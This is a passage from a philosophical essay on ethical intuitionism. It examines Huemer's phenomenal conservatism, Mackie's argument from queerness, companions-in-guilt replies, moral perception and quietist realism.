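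The two views still differ about wishful thinking. A man may be inclined to believe that he will go to heaven only because he wants to, even though it doesn't seem true to him. McNaughton's principle, as he states it, gives this man some justification, and Huemer's does not. A stronger principle, on which *believing* something gives a person some justification for it, is less plausible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*, which Huemer wrote, describes Richard Foley's example of someone whose evidence falls just short of justifying a belief. On the stronger principle, if he believes it anyway, his believing it makes up the shortfall. McNaughton can avoid this problem by counting only inclinations that come before the belief, but he still needs a way to exclude wishes.

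### Does rejecting the principle defeat itself?

Huemer's principle of phenomenal conservatism, as he states it in *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* (2007), holds that if it seems to a person that p, then, in the absence of defeaters, she thereby has at least some justification for believing p. The seeming is enough, so she does not also need a reason to think that her seemings are reliable. However, a faint seeming may give her too little justification to believe p outright.

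Huemer argues that nobody could be justified in rejecting this principle:

1. Apart from cases such as faith and self-deception, we base our beliefs on how things seem to us.
2. A belief is justified only if its basis is a source of justification for it.
3. So if seemings are not a source of justification, none of these beliefs is justified.
4. People who reject phenomenal conservatism do so because it seems false to them, or seems to conflict with other things that seem true.
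5. So if phenomenal conservatism is false, nobody is justified in believing that it is false.

He supports step 2 with the example of Henry, who knows the evidence for evolution but stubbornly refuses to accept the theory. Then his tarot reader tells him evolution is true, and he believes her. Henry has had good reasons all along, but his belief is unjustified because it isn't based on them.

Strictly, the argument does not rule out that phenomenal conservatism is false but nobody can justifiably say so. Huemer thinks we can rule this out by assuming only that something is justified to some extent, which anyone who argues seems to accept.

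Earl Conee objects to step 1, arguing that people often accept an argument's conclusion even though it does not itself seem true, as logicians do when they reject the principle about sets. Huemer can reply that the premises seem true to these people, so their belief still ultimately rests on seemings. Other philosophers think we are sometimes *acquainted* with facts, or directly aware of them, so that someone who sees why two and three make five bases her belief on the fact itself. But logicians once believed the false principle about sets in much the same way, and there was no fact for them to be aware of. Huemer concludes that in both cases people believe because of how things seem.

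Even if we grant the first two steps, we can object, as Peter Markie does, that seemings may justify beliefs only under background conditions that Huemer's principle leaves out. For example, a shopkeeper accepts a banknote because it looks genuine. Whether she is justified may also depend on whether most genuine-looking notes in town are genuine, although that isn't why she accepts it. Huemer holds that any such condition must also help explain why the person has the belief, but this goes well beyond what Henry's case shows. Henry relies on the wrong thing, whereas the shopkeeper relies on the right thing, and her justification may still depend on what the other notes in town are like.

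The argument also doesn't establish which seemings justify. Its conclusion, as stated in a seminar handout quoted in *Huemer's Self-Defeat Argument* (2010), is only that appearances are "sometimes" a source of justification. Someone who trusts her eyes, her memory and her grasp of logic, but not her moral intuitions, can accept that conclusion without defeating herself. Fullmer (2023), in *Moral Realists and the Problem of Moral Knowledge*, compares her to a patient who learns from a psychiatrist that his long-term memory is unreliable, and who can stop trusting it while still trusting his impression that the pan in front of him is hot. Huemer replies that anyone who discriminates between seemings has to identify a relevant difference between them. This is fair, but it shows only that the critic needs a further argument, not that none exists.

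Mizrahi (2014) objects in *Phenomenal Conservatism and Self-defeat Arguments* that defenders of rival theories can construct self-defeat arguments of their own, so Huemer's does not favor his theory over theirs. Huemer considers those arguments unsound. For example, he denies that people believe things *because* a reliable process produced the belief. A more recent objection targets a stronger version of phenomenal conservatism, on which only appearances can ultimately justify a belief. *The problem of mutual defeat in Strong Phenomenal Conservatism* (2026) argues that when appearances conflict, as in optical illusions, they defeat each other. Huemer says that we trust a ruler over the illusion because its result more clearly seems accurate, but the 2026 paper denies that differences in strength solve the problem. An intuitionist can give up the stronger version, since she needs only the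 claim that moral seemings can justify moral beliefs.

### Prejudiced people and deceived ones

If a belief gains some justification just by seeming true, then some alarming beliefs have some justification. Michael Tooley imagines a man to whom it seems true that he should kill everyone outside his religion. Huemer answers that any real fanatic has plenty of defeaters, such as the existence of many conflicting religions, and that acting on a belief requires a great deal of justification when lives are at stake. If we imagine away all the defeaters, he thinks, the case becomes too strange for us to put much trust in our intuitions about it. That may be so, but the same objection could apply to intuitions about runaway trolleys, which are also far from everyday experience.

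Susanna Siegel has a more ordinary example. Jill believes for no good reason that Jack is angry, and this makes his face look angry to her. She doesn't know that her belief has affected what she sees. On Huemer's principle, she now has some justification for a belief that she had no good reason to hold. Some defenders of the principle say that Jill is irrational although her belief has become rational, and others say that her belief is justified but she is to blame for it.

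Something similar could happen in ethics. A slaveowner may want to believe that the suffering of the people he owns hardly matters, and after enough years it may seem so to him. Besong thinks whether a moral seeming justifies a belief has to depend on its origin as well as how it feels. Huemer can say that the slaveowner would have a defeater if he found out where his seeming came from, but the slaveowner is unlikely to investigate.

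Huemer accepts that people's beliefs can be justified even if almost all of them are false. A brain in a vat, to which a computer feeds experiences just like ours, believes that it has hands for the same reason we do, so on his view its belief is justified too. Laurence BonJour objects that justified beliefs should be likely to be true, and asks for a reason to think that beliefs based on seemings are. Huemer replies that BonJour himself rejects this demand when others apply it to intuition. He adds that most of what seems true to him, such as that there is a table in front of him, does seem to *be* true, but the brain in the vat could say the same.

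A reliabilist would amend the principle so that a seeming justifies a belief only if seemings of that sort are usually true. The shopkeeper would then lose her justification if forgeries flooded the town, even before she heard about them. In *Evidence Is Seemings*, Huemer objects that reliabilism also has the opposite problem, because it would justify someone in using a reliable method that did not seem reliable to him. A gambler who thought his hunches were worthless would be justified in betting on them if they usually came true.

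These cases support Huemer on the question of what it is reasonable to believe. But a moral realist also wants to know what is actually right and wrong, and that requires our moral seemings to be connected with the moral facts as well as reasonable to go by. On the reliabilist's version, intuitions give no justification unless they are usually right, while Huemer's version allows them some justification but leaves open whether they amount to knowledge.

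### Can anyone check an intuition?

If I doubt whether a table is real, I can touch it. But it is hard to see how I could check whether enjoyment is better than suffering, except by again consulting my intuitions or somebody else's.

Huemer has three replies. First, I can check one belief against another only if the second already has some justification, so someone who demands a check on every belief will never complete one. Second, we can't check memory in general without relying on memory, or reasoning without reasoning. Third, touching a table is a kind of perception, and if it counts as a check on what I see, then other intuitions should count as a check on an intuition. For example, someone to whom abortion seems wrong can ask whether it seems wrong to others. He can also consider Judith Jarvis Thomson's story about a person who wakes up attached to a violinist who will die if she disconnects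 herself. If it seems to him that she may disconnect herself, he has to explain how abortion differs. Huemer says many intuitions fail tests like these.

So the demand for a wholly independent check is too strong. But some seemings are easier to check than others. Fullmer points out that if I seem to remember visiting the zoo yesterday, I can check my memory by perception, since a photograph can confirm it. He thinks we can check logic by perception too. If a ball is under one of three cups, and not under the second or third, I can infer that it is under the first, then lift the cup and look.

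The photograph is a real test of my memory, since it might have shown me at home, but looking under the cup isn't a real test of the inference. If I found nothing there, I would conclude that I had missed the ball under one of the other cups or that somebody had palmed it, not that the inference was invalid. So memory has an advantage over moral intuition here, but it is much less clear that logic does.

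Perception also has an advantage over moral intuition because, as Lenman stresses, we have a theory of how eyes work but none of how moral intuitions work. We needed our eyes to discover that theory, but scientists could still have found that eyes are very bad at detecting what is in front of us.

To check a moral intuition, people mostly have to rely on whether others agree, and the value of that agreement depends on how independently they formed their views. Two witnesses who saw a robbery from opposite ends of a street can confirm each other's stories, but someone who only heard about it from a witness can't confirm that witness's story. Agreement among people who grew up with the same moral teaching may be closer to the second case.

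### Which premise is more obvious?

Huemer calls error theorists nihilists, and considers one of their arguments:

1. If anything were good or bad, every rational being would necessarily be motivated to pursue it or avoid it.
2. Nothing could motivate every rational being in this way.
3. So nothing is good or bad.

Nihilism implies that a nuclear war would not be bad. G. E. Moore answered sceptics by saying that it is more plausible to reject one of their premises than to think that we know nothing. Huemer answers nihilists the same way. He says that enjoyment is at least sometimes better than excruciating pain, so some things are good or bad, and one of the nihilist's premises must be false. His argument and the nihilist's are both valid, so we have to decide whose premises are more plausible. Huemer finds the claim that enjoyment is better than agony far more obvious than the premise that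 nothing could motivate every rational being. In a later post, also called *Moral Knowledge*, he says that if the premise "weird things don't exist" led us to conclude that Hitler did nothing wrong, it would be more rational to accept that weird things exist.

Nihilists will object that this begs the question, since Huemer's premise is what they deny. Huemer replies that realists likewise deny the nihilist's premises, taken together, and that it can't matter who spoke first. He is right, because if nobody could use a premise that an opponent rejects, nobody could argue against a consistent opponent.

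But comparing how obvious the premises are does not answer every kind of argument. The usher who tells the juror about the tinted lamps gives the juror a reason to stop relying on how the courtroom wall looks, but no evidence that it isn't green. The juror can't answer him by saying that it looks *very* green. Similarly, if nihilists could show that agony would seem bad to us whether or not it was, Huemer could not reply that its badness is obvious. His argument works better against nihilists who start from a general principle about what can exist.

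Even if the argument refutes nihilism, it doesn't establish realism. In a comment under the later post, a reader points out that a sunset is clearly more beautiful than a dirty toilet, and that this is more plausible than the premises of arguments against aesthetic facts. Yet plenty of people who agree about the sunset don't think that beauty is independent of everyone's attitudes. Lenman similarly thinks that moral intuitions express what we care about as we try to agree on how to live together, and that we can trust them without taking them to represent independent facts. He can therefore say as firmly as Huemer that Hitler did something wrong. Huemer has separate arguments against such views, and his realism depends on them.

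### Thought or feeling?

On Huemer's account, when torture seems wrong to someone, she is in the same kind of state as when an inference seems valid to her, and only the subject matter differs. Kauppinen, in *A Humean Theory of Moral Intuition*, accepts Huemer's definition of an intuition and a principle very like phenomenal conservatism, but he thinks our substantive moral intuitions, the ones about which things are right or wrong, consist of emotions. Sabine Roeser also connected moral intuitions with emotions in *Moral Emotions and Intuitions* (2011), and Christine Tappolet holds a related view, on which emotions present things as having value or disvalue.

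Kauppinen acquired the intuition that torture is wrong when he read descriptions of it in Holocaust literature as a teenager. He says the experience gripped him in a way that seeing the validity of an argument does not. Moral seemings can also move people to act against their beliefs. Kauppinen is fairly convinced that giving money to beggars does no good, but when he passes one in the rain, it sometimes seems to him that he ought to give this time, and he feels pulled to do it. Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to report Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but reporting him doesn't seem right, so Huck lies to protect him.

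Kauppinen thinks a purely intellectual state could not motivate anyone in this way. He takes this assumption from Hume, and intuitionists often reject it. According to McNaughton, Huemer thinks moral beliefs can motivate people by themselves. If they can, Huck's lie is no evidence that his intuition was an emotion. The difference in how moral and logical intuitions feel is better evidence, though it is strongest for vivid cases like torture.

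Kauppinen argues that emotions, unlike mere sensations such as a stomach ache, present things as being a certain way, and so could justify beliefs. A flight appears dangerous to someone who is afraid of flying, even if she believes that it is safe. Moral emotions, he thinks, include a demand on other people. He resents drivers who go slowly in good weather, but doesn't expect anybody else to. When a driver cuts in front of him, though, he expects everyone to share his reaction, and is disposed to blame those who don't. On his view, an act appears wrong to us through such feelings. He trusts them most when people have taken up what Hume called the common point of view, by getting the facts right and setting aside their own interests and attachments.

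One difficulty is that people can have moral intuitions without feeling much. Kauppinen accepts that formal intuitions are intellectual, such as the intuition that "better than" is transitive, meaning that anything better than B is also better than whatever B is better than. He also says that some emotions are calm. And he suggests that after reading about the footbridge case hundreds of times, he may no longer have the intuition that pushing the man is wrong, but may only be drawn to believe it by the same sentiment that once produced the intuition. But it would be odd if the philosophers who had thought longest about the case were the ones who had no intuition about it.

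Kauppinen has two replies to those who, like Price, think that emotions merely accompany moral intuitions. The modest reply is that only some moral intuitions are emotional, perhaps those about particular cases, while intuitions about general principles are intellectual. In the bold reply, he compares being wrong to being funny. Something strikes us as funny only if it amuses us, although we can believe that it is funny on someone else's word. Perhaps an act is wrong just when anyone at the common point of view would endorse disapproving of it. In that case, Kauppinen argues, an act can appear wrong to us only through our disapproval.

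On the modest reply, we might still know Ross's principles by reason, as he thought, but our belief that the surgeon may not kill the healthy patient would get its initial support from feeling. An intuitionist can accept this, because the belief would still be justified without inference. She would no longer have to explain how thought alone could justify that belief, although the problem would remain for Ross's principles. Reasoning would still matter, because people have to work out the facts and imagine themselves in the patient's position before their feelings can give their beliefs much support.

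The bold reply is harder for a realist to accept because it makes wrongness depend on how hypothetical people would respond, which the strict definition of moral realism rules out. A strict realist who thinks that some moral intuitions are emotions must therefore give the modest reply and explain why indignation should be a guide to facts that do not depend on anyone's attitudes.

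## Is moral intuition a mysterious faculty?

Whether moral intuitions are thoughts or feelings, a critic may ask how anyone could learn from them what is really right or wrong. Eyes respond to light and ears to sound, but wrongness gives off nothing for a mind to detect. Many philosophers have therefore seen intuitionists as claiming to have a sixth sense. Karl Popper, whom Huemer quotes in *Moral Knowledge*, thought they believed in a faculty of intellectual "seeing" that is never wrong.

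Popper was mistaken about the last part. Huemer thinks intuitions can be wrong, like any other seeming, and that few intuitionists, if any, have denied it.

A fallible faculty can still be mysterious. Some critics argue that intuition would be unlike any other way of knowing, while others argue that the word "intuition" does not name a way of knowing at all. A third group thinks that moral facts would be too strange for anyone to know.

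### Mackie's argument from queerness

J. L. Mackie gave the best-known version of the charge in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Mackie, an error theorist, wrote that to know objective moral facts we would need a special faculty "utterly different from our ordinary ways of knowing everything else". He listed the ordinary ways as sensory perception, introspection, framing and confirming explanatory hypotheses, inference, logical construction and conceptual analysis.

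None of our ordinary ways of knowing seems to reveal that a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient. A camera in the operating theatre would not record the wrongness, and I can discover only that I disapprove by introspection. We can explain everything that happens in the theatre without mentioning wrongness. If Hume was right, we can't infer a moral conclusion without a moral premise. If Moore was right, we can't construct wrongness out of non-moral facts the way we construct the average family out of facts about actual families. We may learn what people mean by "wrong" through conceptual analysis without learning whether anything is wrong.

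Mackie's argument then runs:

1. If we know any objective moral truths, we know them in one of the ordinary ways, by a combination of them, or through a special faculty.
2. The ordinary ways cannot give us this knowledge, even in combination.
3. We have no special faculty.
4. So we do not know any objective moral truths.

Mackie wanted to conclude that there *are* no objective values, which takes a further step. *The Argument from Queerness*, an encyclopedia article, adds that a value nobody could know about might as well not exist. A realist could reject this, since there are presumably facts about the distant past that nobody will ever discover. But that reply keeps moral facts by giving up moral knowledge, which intuitionists think we have, so they have to deny one of the first three premises.

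According to the same article, Mackie rejected objective values because they are odd in a way that nothing in a scientific picture of the world is, not merely because they are odd. He believed in modern physics, which includes odd things such as black holes and quarks.

### What would be so strange about moral facts?

Mackie thought we would need a strange faculty to know moral facts because the facts themselves would be strange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* points out that his argument about knowledge therefore depends on his argument about what exists.

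One of Mackie's illustrations was Plato's Form of the Good. Anyone acquainted with it would pursue it, whatever else they wanted, as though it had "to-be-pursuedness" built into it. It is hard to see how something that exists independently of us could have this power, but a realist need not think that moral facts have it. Suppose a woman on a train finds a wallet and runs after the man who dropped it, because she believes that returning it is right. If he had stolen the wallet, her belief would have been false, but she would still have held it and run just as fast. Her belief moves her whether or not it is true, so rightness itself does not have to motivate anyone.

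A realist who agrees with Hume that beliefs alone can't motivate people can say that moral beliefs motivate them only when combined with a desire. Some people, for example, seem to know they ought to return a lost wallet without caring whether they do.

It is harder to explain away the idea that moral facts give people reasons regardless of what they want. If keeping the wallet is wrong, that is a reason not to keep it, even for someone who needs the money and will feel no guilt. Mackie found such reasons too strange to believe in. A naturalist who identifies goodness with something like health avoids positing strange properties, but still has to explain how a fact about health could give anyone a reason to act, whatever they want.

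Mackie also asked how moral facts are connected to natural ones. Two acts can't differ *only* in that one is wrong. If it is wrong to push one man off a bridge but not another, there must be some further difference, such as the second man's consent. Yet the natural facts don't seem to logically entail the wrongness, so it is unclear what rules out a world otherwise just like ours in which the first push isn't wrong. Some realists reply that minds depend on brains without logical entailment, and nobody doubts that minds exist. But arguably we can make sense of a mind that depends on something other than matter, but not of moral facts that depend on nothing natural. The connection in ethics therefore seems tighter, and realists have more to explain.

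### Does "intuition" name a way of finding out?

In *Ethical Intuitionism*, Strawson (1949) wrote a dialogue in which a character called North tries to refute people who deny moral facts. "You know very well," North tells them, that Brown did wrong in beating his wife. The other character, West, thinks the trouble is about knowing and learning. He says we find out about the external world by looking and listening, about ourselves by feeling, and about other people by doing all of these. West doesn't want to deny that Brown did wrong, but he has not heard how we find this out.

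Later in the dialogue West compares "right" with "red". Price had held that we get simple ideas, including the idea of rightness, from immediate perception by the senses or the understanding. West assumes that a person who says "I know what red is, but I've never seen it" has contradicted himself. On Price's theory it should be equally absurd to say "I know what 'right' means, but I've never intuited rightness", but it doesn't sound absurd.

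This is a good argument against Price's theory of where ideas come from, but an intuitionist doesn't need that theory. People learn the word "valid" without any experience they would call intuiting validity. They have also had intuitions in Huemer's sense, whether or not they call them intuitions.

Strawson also questioned what people intuit. Suppose North says we see that keeping a promise entails acting rightly. This fails when keeping the promise means driving past an accident. North could add that the act must have no feature that makes it wrong. But to use this rule, he would have to list every feature that could make it wrong to keep a promise, and each item would need exceptions too, without end. Ross's principles avoid this regress because he claims only that a promise counts in favour of an act. J. R. Lucas (1971), in *Ethical Intuitionism II*, continued the dialogue with a character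 who agrees to bury intuitionism but thinks "we ought to bury some of the grave-diggers too". This character says that Ross had made mistakes but was much less wrong than most who had written since the war.

In *Ethics* (1954), P. H. Nowell-Smith attacked the comparison between intuition and sight. We can use tests to show a colour-blind man that he is missing something, and he can check the results himself. No similar test exists for moral blindness, so people who disagree can only accuse each other of it. Critics have often added that anyone could then claim anything. If Thelma can be justified in believing that eating meat is wrong without giving a reason, Louise can be justified in believing the opposite.

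Huemer accepts this, provided that Louise really has the intuition. Someone who looked up and saw a red sky would also have some justification for believing that the sky was red. It doesn't follow that every moral claim is justified. Some people claim intuitions because they can't be bothered to give their reasons. Huemer compares them to lying eyewitnesses, who don't discredit eyesight. But a photograph can show that an eyewitness lied, and there is no such simple way to check whether Thelma or Louise is right.

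In *Contemporary Moral Philosophy* (1967), G. J. Warnock made the broader complaint that intuitionists had asked people to believe in a great body of moral facts without saying how anyone knows them, how they relate to the rest of the world, or why they matter so much to what we do. He suspected that intuitionists had not been curious about these questions. An intuitionist still has to answer them even if Mackie's argument fails.

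### What Mackie's list leaves out

Mackie himself wrote that the best reply for a believer in objective values is "to look for companions in guilt". In *Introduction*, which opens a collection of essays on this strategy, Cowie and Rowland explain that it depends on the claims that the argument against morality applies equally to some other subject and that rejecting that subject would be unacceptable.

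Huemer's first companion for moral intuition is the claim that nothing can be red all over and green all over at once. Looking at coloured things does not explain how we know this. Nobody has ever seen a green thing that was also red all over, but nobody has seen a green thing a million miles long either. Yet we can imagine finding the enormously long one, whereas it would be senseless even to look for one that was also red all over. If you discovered that all your experiences of colour had been hallucinations, you would have to investigate again what sizes green things come in, but you would not start to wonder whether real red things are sometimes green.

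If the claim were true by definition, someone should be able to define "red" and "green" and derive the claim from those definitions. Huemer says nobody has. Defining the colours by the wavelengths of light that things reflect would imply that nobody three hundred years ago understood the word "red" or knew whether red things could be green.

His second companion comes from logic. If Socrates is a man and all men are chauvinists, then Socrates is a chauvinist. We don't see or hear that this argument is valid. We might infer its validity from a rule about all arguments of this form, but then we would have to know the rule, and applying it would take another inference, which starts the regress in Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the tortoise. Some philosophers say that people can reason correctly just by being disposed to, without knowing any truths of logic. Even if they are right, we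 do know that this argument is valid, and nothing on Mackie's list explains how.

So either we don't know these things or the list is too short. Mackie could hardly say we don't know any logic, since he needed it to argue against objective values. Huemer concludes that intuition is one of our ordinary ways of knowing. He doesn't think it is an objection that the other ways can't explain intuition, since introspection and reasoning can't explain how we know things by sight either.

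This answers the charge that all intuition is peculiar, but intuitions about morality may still be. Huemer replies that moral intuitions differ from others only in their subject matter. Critics think this difference matters a great deal.

### Are logic and mathematics different?

One suggestion is that people made the laws of logic true by adopting conventions. Huemer tests this by comparing two sentences. "Americans drive on the right" is true by convention, because Americans could make it false by changing sides, without changing what the sentence means. We could make "The argument about Socrates is valid" false by giving "valid" a new meaning, but this doesn't show that it is true by convention. We could make "Sharks have teeth" false in the same way, by giving "teeth" a new meaning, and sharks would still have teeth.

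A better suggestion is that logic is analytic, so anyone who knows what "all" means can know that the argument is valid. *The Argument from Queerness* accepts that we grasp some elementary logical truths without inferring them, and says the same must be true in ethics, because there are elementary moral truths "however trivial or vacuous". This is hard to deny, but it doesn't help an intuitionist much. If "murder" means wrongful killing, everyone who understands the word knows that murder is wrong. Ross's principles are not trivial in this way, although Cuneo and Shafer-Landau hold that some substantive moral claims are conceptual truths too.

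The example of red and green is more useful to the intuitionist, since nobody has shown that it is analytic. A critic can say that anyone who has seen both colours knows what they are like, and can see from this that they exclude each other. But someone who has been in agony can say that she knows what it is like, and can see from this that it is bad. The comparison is fairly convincing for pain but less so for promises, because no experience of having promised seems to reveal a duty.

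Realists have compared ethics with mathematics at least since Clarke. Numbers are not in space or time and don't cause anything, so if these features made moral facts unknowable, we couldn't know that seven and five make twelve either. According to Cowie and Rowland, there are two common objections to this comparison. One is that philosophers of mathematics also worry about how anyone could know about such objects, so scepticism about them is less absurd than it sounds. The other is that science needs mathematics but doesn't need ethics. An engineer cannot work out whether a bridge will hold without using numbers, so every bridge that stays up gives some indirect support to arithmetic, but none to the claim that promises are binding.

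This difference is real, but it may not bear on how we know mathematics. Children know that seven and five make twelve before they have heard of engineering, and mathematicians accept many theorems that nobody has applied. The success of science could reassure someone who doubted arithmetic, but it wouldn't explain how we came to know it. Mackie hoped that philosophers could explain mathematical knowledge by the ordinary methods on his list. If they can, intuitionists can no longer cite mathematics as a parallel case and will have to rely on the examples of colours and Socrates.

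Mathematicians also agree with one another much more than moralists do, and when they disagree they can go through a proof line by line to find the mistake. The greater disagreement among moralists doesn't show that there are no moral facts. Cowie and Rowland mention people who think the earth is about 6,000 years old and won't accept the geologists' figure of 4.5 billion. There is still a fact about the earth's age, but geologists can explain how they found it.

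### Reasons for belief

Many realists now prefer to defend morality by comparing it with something else that is also about what people ought to do. John McDowell had earlier used a comparison with colour to argue that values could depend on our sensibilities and still be objective. Roses are red partly because of how they look to us, yet a person who calls them blue is wrong. But an object's colour doesn't by itself imply that anyone ought to do anything, and strict realists want values that don't depend on human sensibilities.

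Beliefs are a closer match. If a coin comes up heads, that is no reason to believe that the number of stars is even. Someone who believed it on those grounds would be unreasonable, even if he enjoyed believing it and everyone around him did the same. In *The Normative Web* (2007), Terence Cuneo built a whole argument for moral realism on this comparison. A review of *The Normative Web* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes that other philosophers had raised the idea in passing, but that Cuneo was the first to take it any distance. In outline:

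1. If there are no moral facts, there are no facts about what it is reasonable to believe.
2. There are facts about what it is reasonable to believe.
3. So there are moral facts.

The first premise is plausible only if Mackie's objections to moral facts apply equally to these other facts, and many of those objections seem to. For example, we cannot observe that a belief is unreasonable, and that unreasonableness counts against the belief whatever the believer wants. The second premise is awkward to deny, because anyone who denies it must also say there is no reason to accept error theory.

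This companion also avoids the difficulty about science. Mackie's list includes confirming hypotheses, which requires some idea of what counts as a good reason to believe one. So one of his ordinary ways of knowing seems to depend on knowledge that the list does not explain.

Jonas Olson, an error theorist, accepts the comparison between moral reasons and reasons for belief, and rejects both. He thinks the rules of reasoning resemble the rules of chess, which specify how to move but give nobody a reason to play. He can still say the small footprints on the lawn are evidence of a hedgehog, because he takes that to be an ordinary fact about what the footprints make likely. He denies only that this evidence gives us a further, binding reason to believe there was a hedgehog. His position is consistent, but it means he can't say we ought to believe error theory, only that the evidence supports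 it.

Christopher Cowie holds that arguments like Cuneo's are either unsound or redundant. Cuneo has to defend his second premise against someone who finds binding reasons incredible. If he has no defence, the argument fails. If he has one, he has already shown that there are reasons of the sort Mackie rejected, and no longer needs the comparison with morality. In a later book, *Morality and Epistemic Judgement*, Cowie also argues that moral error theory leaves our judgements about what to believe intact. Louise Hanson replies that the dilemma confuses two ways of reading these arguments, one about what exists and one about how a debate should go. On the second reading, the comparison could still be useful against an opponent who had never noticed how much he relies on reasons for belief.

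If Cuneo is right that some reasons bind us regardless of our desires, Mackie's general claim that there are no such reasons is false. But *The Argument from Queerness* points out that these reasons might all concern consistency and coherence. We would then have a binding reason not to contradict ourselves, but perhaps none to keep a promise. So the existence of such reasons wouldn't show that the surgeon acts wrongly, or explain how we know it.

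### Universals

An answer to Warnock has to describe what happens when someone "sees" a moral truth. In his earlier encyclopedia entry on intuitionism, Stratton-Lake distinguishes two things this could mean. On most modern accounts, intuitions are seemings, which can be false. Price seems to have thought of intuition as *apprehension*, in which the mind has the fact itself before it. Nobody can apprehend a fact that doesn't exist, just as nobody can see a cat that isn't there. An intuitionist could hold that some intuitions are apprehensions and others only seem to be, although we can't tell them apart by introspection. Stratton-Lake doubts that anyone has defended this view. It would give realists direct contact with moral facts, but they would then have a greater need to explain what that contact is.

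Elsewhere in *Ethical Intuitionism*, Huemer borrows an idea from Bertrand Russell, who held in 1912 that all a priori knowledge concerns the relations between universals. A universal is something that many things can have in common, such as redness. Anyone who knows what red, orange and yellow are like can tell that orange is between red and yellow without examining more orange things. Huemer thinks moral knowledge works similarly. A person who grasps what enjoyment and suffering are, and what it is for one thing to be better than another, can see how they are related. He attributes mistakes to grasping a universal in a confused or incomplete way.

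This explains, as a sixth sense would not, why we learn basic moral truths by thinking rather than looking, why a few examples can be enough, and why we don't expect to find a country where agony is better than enjoyment. It also treats ethics like other subjects, since the same kind of grasp would tell us about red and green.

But the account explains less about how anyone grasps a universal like goodness. We grasp orange by seeing orange things, which look between red and yellow. If we judge whether someone's grasp of goodness is clear enough by whether his moral intuitions are correct, our reasoning is circular. Moore and Ross both thought about goodness and promises for most of their lives, and it is hard to tell which of them had the confused grasp without first deciding which of them was right. A nihilist can also accept that redness exists and still deny that there is a universal of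 wrongness to grasp.

### What an act is

Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau argue in *The Moral Universe* (2024) that the moral status of some kinds of act is "part and parcel" of their essence, by which they mean what it is to be an act of that kind. On this view, if torturing an innocent person for fun is wrong, its wrongness is part of what such torture is, rather than an incidental feature of it.

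*The Moral Universe* takes part of its inspiration from Price, and its chapter on moral reality has a section called "Pricean Reflection". Price thought that intuition is the use of the understanding to discern the nature of things. He asked his opponents to consider the eternal misery of an innocent being. If they said it merely appeared wrong to them, he asked what reason they had to doubt that appearance.

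Essences give a better answer than universals to Mackie's puzzle about how moral facts depend on natural ones. If wrongness is part of what this kind of torture is, there can't be a world exactly like ours in which the same act isn't wrong, any more than there can be a triangle with four sides. It is also less surprising that we can learn about the wrongness by reflecting on the act, since the wrongness would be part of the act's nature.

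Still, an act can have an essence without people knowing it. Being H2O may be part of what water is, but people reflected on water for thousands of years without discovering this. So we need to know why thinking reveals the essence of torture when it didn't reveal the essence of water. Price's question is fair, but it relies on how the case appears and doesn't explain why the appearance is right. People have also been wrong about what belongs to the nature of things. A slaveowner might have said, after what he took to be careful reflection, that obedience is part of what it is to be a servant. If we say that he only seemed to apprehend an essence, while Price really did, we label him wrong and Price right without explaining the difference. In *The Moral Universe*, Bengson and his co-authors concentrate on what morality is and what authority it has, and they leave its other dimensions to a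 separate book, *Grasping Morality*.

### Seeing injustice

Other philosophers think Mackie was wrong to rule out perception. Sarah McGrath's working hypothesis, according to a review of her *Moral Knowledge*, is that people can get moral knowledge in any of the ways they get ordinary empirical knowledge, and that their efforts can fail in all the same ways. If so, they can sometimes get it by perception. Werner, in *Seeing What's Right and Wrong*, calls his related view "a posteriori" intuitionism because he grounds our access to moral properties in perceptual experience. Audi, who explained our knowledge of general principles by our understanding of them, thinks we can also literally perceive that a particular act is unjust.

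In a review of Audi's *Moral Perception*, Taggart gives the example of a teacher who has read a student's paper, knows that it clearly deserves an A, and watches a colleague mark it B. On Audi's view, she sees both the low mark and the injustice, which the low mark explains, much as someone can hear both the loudness of a voice and the anger in it.

This fits many people's experience. A passer-by who turns a corner and finds boys setting fire to a cat doesn't seem to go through an argument before noticing that they are doing something wrong. If she perceives the wrongness, she needs no special faculty. She could also have become better at perceiving it, as people learn to hear anger in a voice or see that a chess move is weak.

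The teacher, however, sees the injustice only because she knows what the paper deserved. A visitor with equally good eyesight would just see someone writing a B. The teacher also seems to rely on the principle that it is unjust to give people less than they deserve, and if so, we still need to explain how she knows that principle. Sturgeon's physicist with the vapour trail is in a similar position. A defender of moral perception can reply that knowledge may shape what we see without serving as a premise, as when someone who has learned Greek hears words where others hear noise. But although learning Greek makes a person better at hearing Greek, it is less clear that moral training makes a person better at seeing injustice, since it might only make her quicker to see whatever her teachers disapproved of.

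Perception also can't explain all our moral beliefs, because many of them are about cases we have only imagined, such as a surgeon killing a healthy patient to give away the organs. An intuitionist who wants to use such cases still needs to explain what we learn by thinking about them.

### Realism without a moral realm

Thomas Nagel, Ronald Dworkin, Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon think it is a mistake to look for contact between our minds and moral truths. Other philosophers call their view quietist or relaxed realism. They hold that there are objective truths about right and wrong, or about what we have reason to do, but that these truths don't describe a special part of reality that our minds would have to reach. Dworkin mockingly gave the name "morons" to the moral particles his opponents seemed to be looking for.

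Scanlon compares ethics with mathematics in a different way from Clarke. To find out whether there is a prime number between 13 and 19, we do some arithmetic. We don't first need to establish that numbers exist in some further sense, or that we are in contact with them. Scanlon says we discover truths about reasons, like mathematical truths, "simply by thinking about these subjects in the right way". So if someone asks how we know that the surgeon may not kill the patient, we should discuss the patient, what people may do to one another, and whether some other case should change our minds. On this view, Mackie was asking for a kind of explanation that moral truths don't need.

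If this is right, most of the mystery disappears. But Bengson and his co-authors complain that quietists also give up explanations a realist should want, such as why fundamental moral principles hold and how moral facts connect to the rest of the world. They think any view that does this must leave "something crucial unexplained". A quietist will say that explanations have to stop somewhere, and that appealing to essences only postpones the stopping point. That is a fair reply, although it would not have satisfied Warnock.

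Quietists also risk giving up the realism they set out to defend. Strawson's West pointed out that people who deny "objective moral characteristics" don't want to deny that Brown did wrong. If the quietist says only that Brown did wrong, Lenman can agree, and so can any expressivist. If the quietist adds that it would have been wrong even if everybody had approved of it, an expressivist can say this too, and mean to condemn wife-beating wherever it happens, including where people approve of it.

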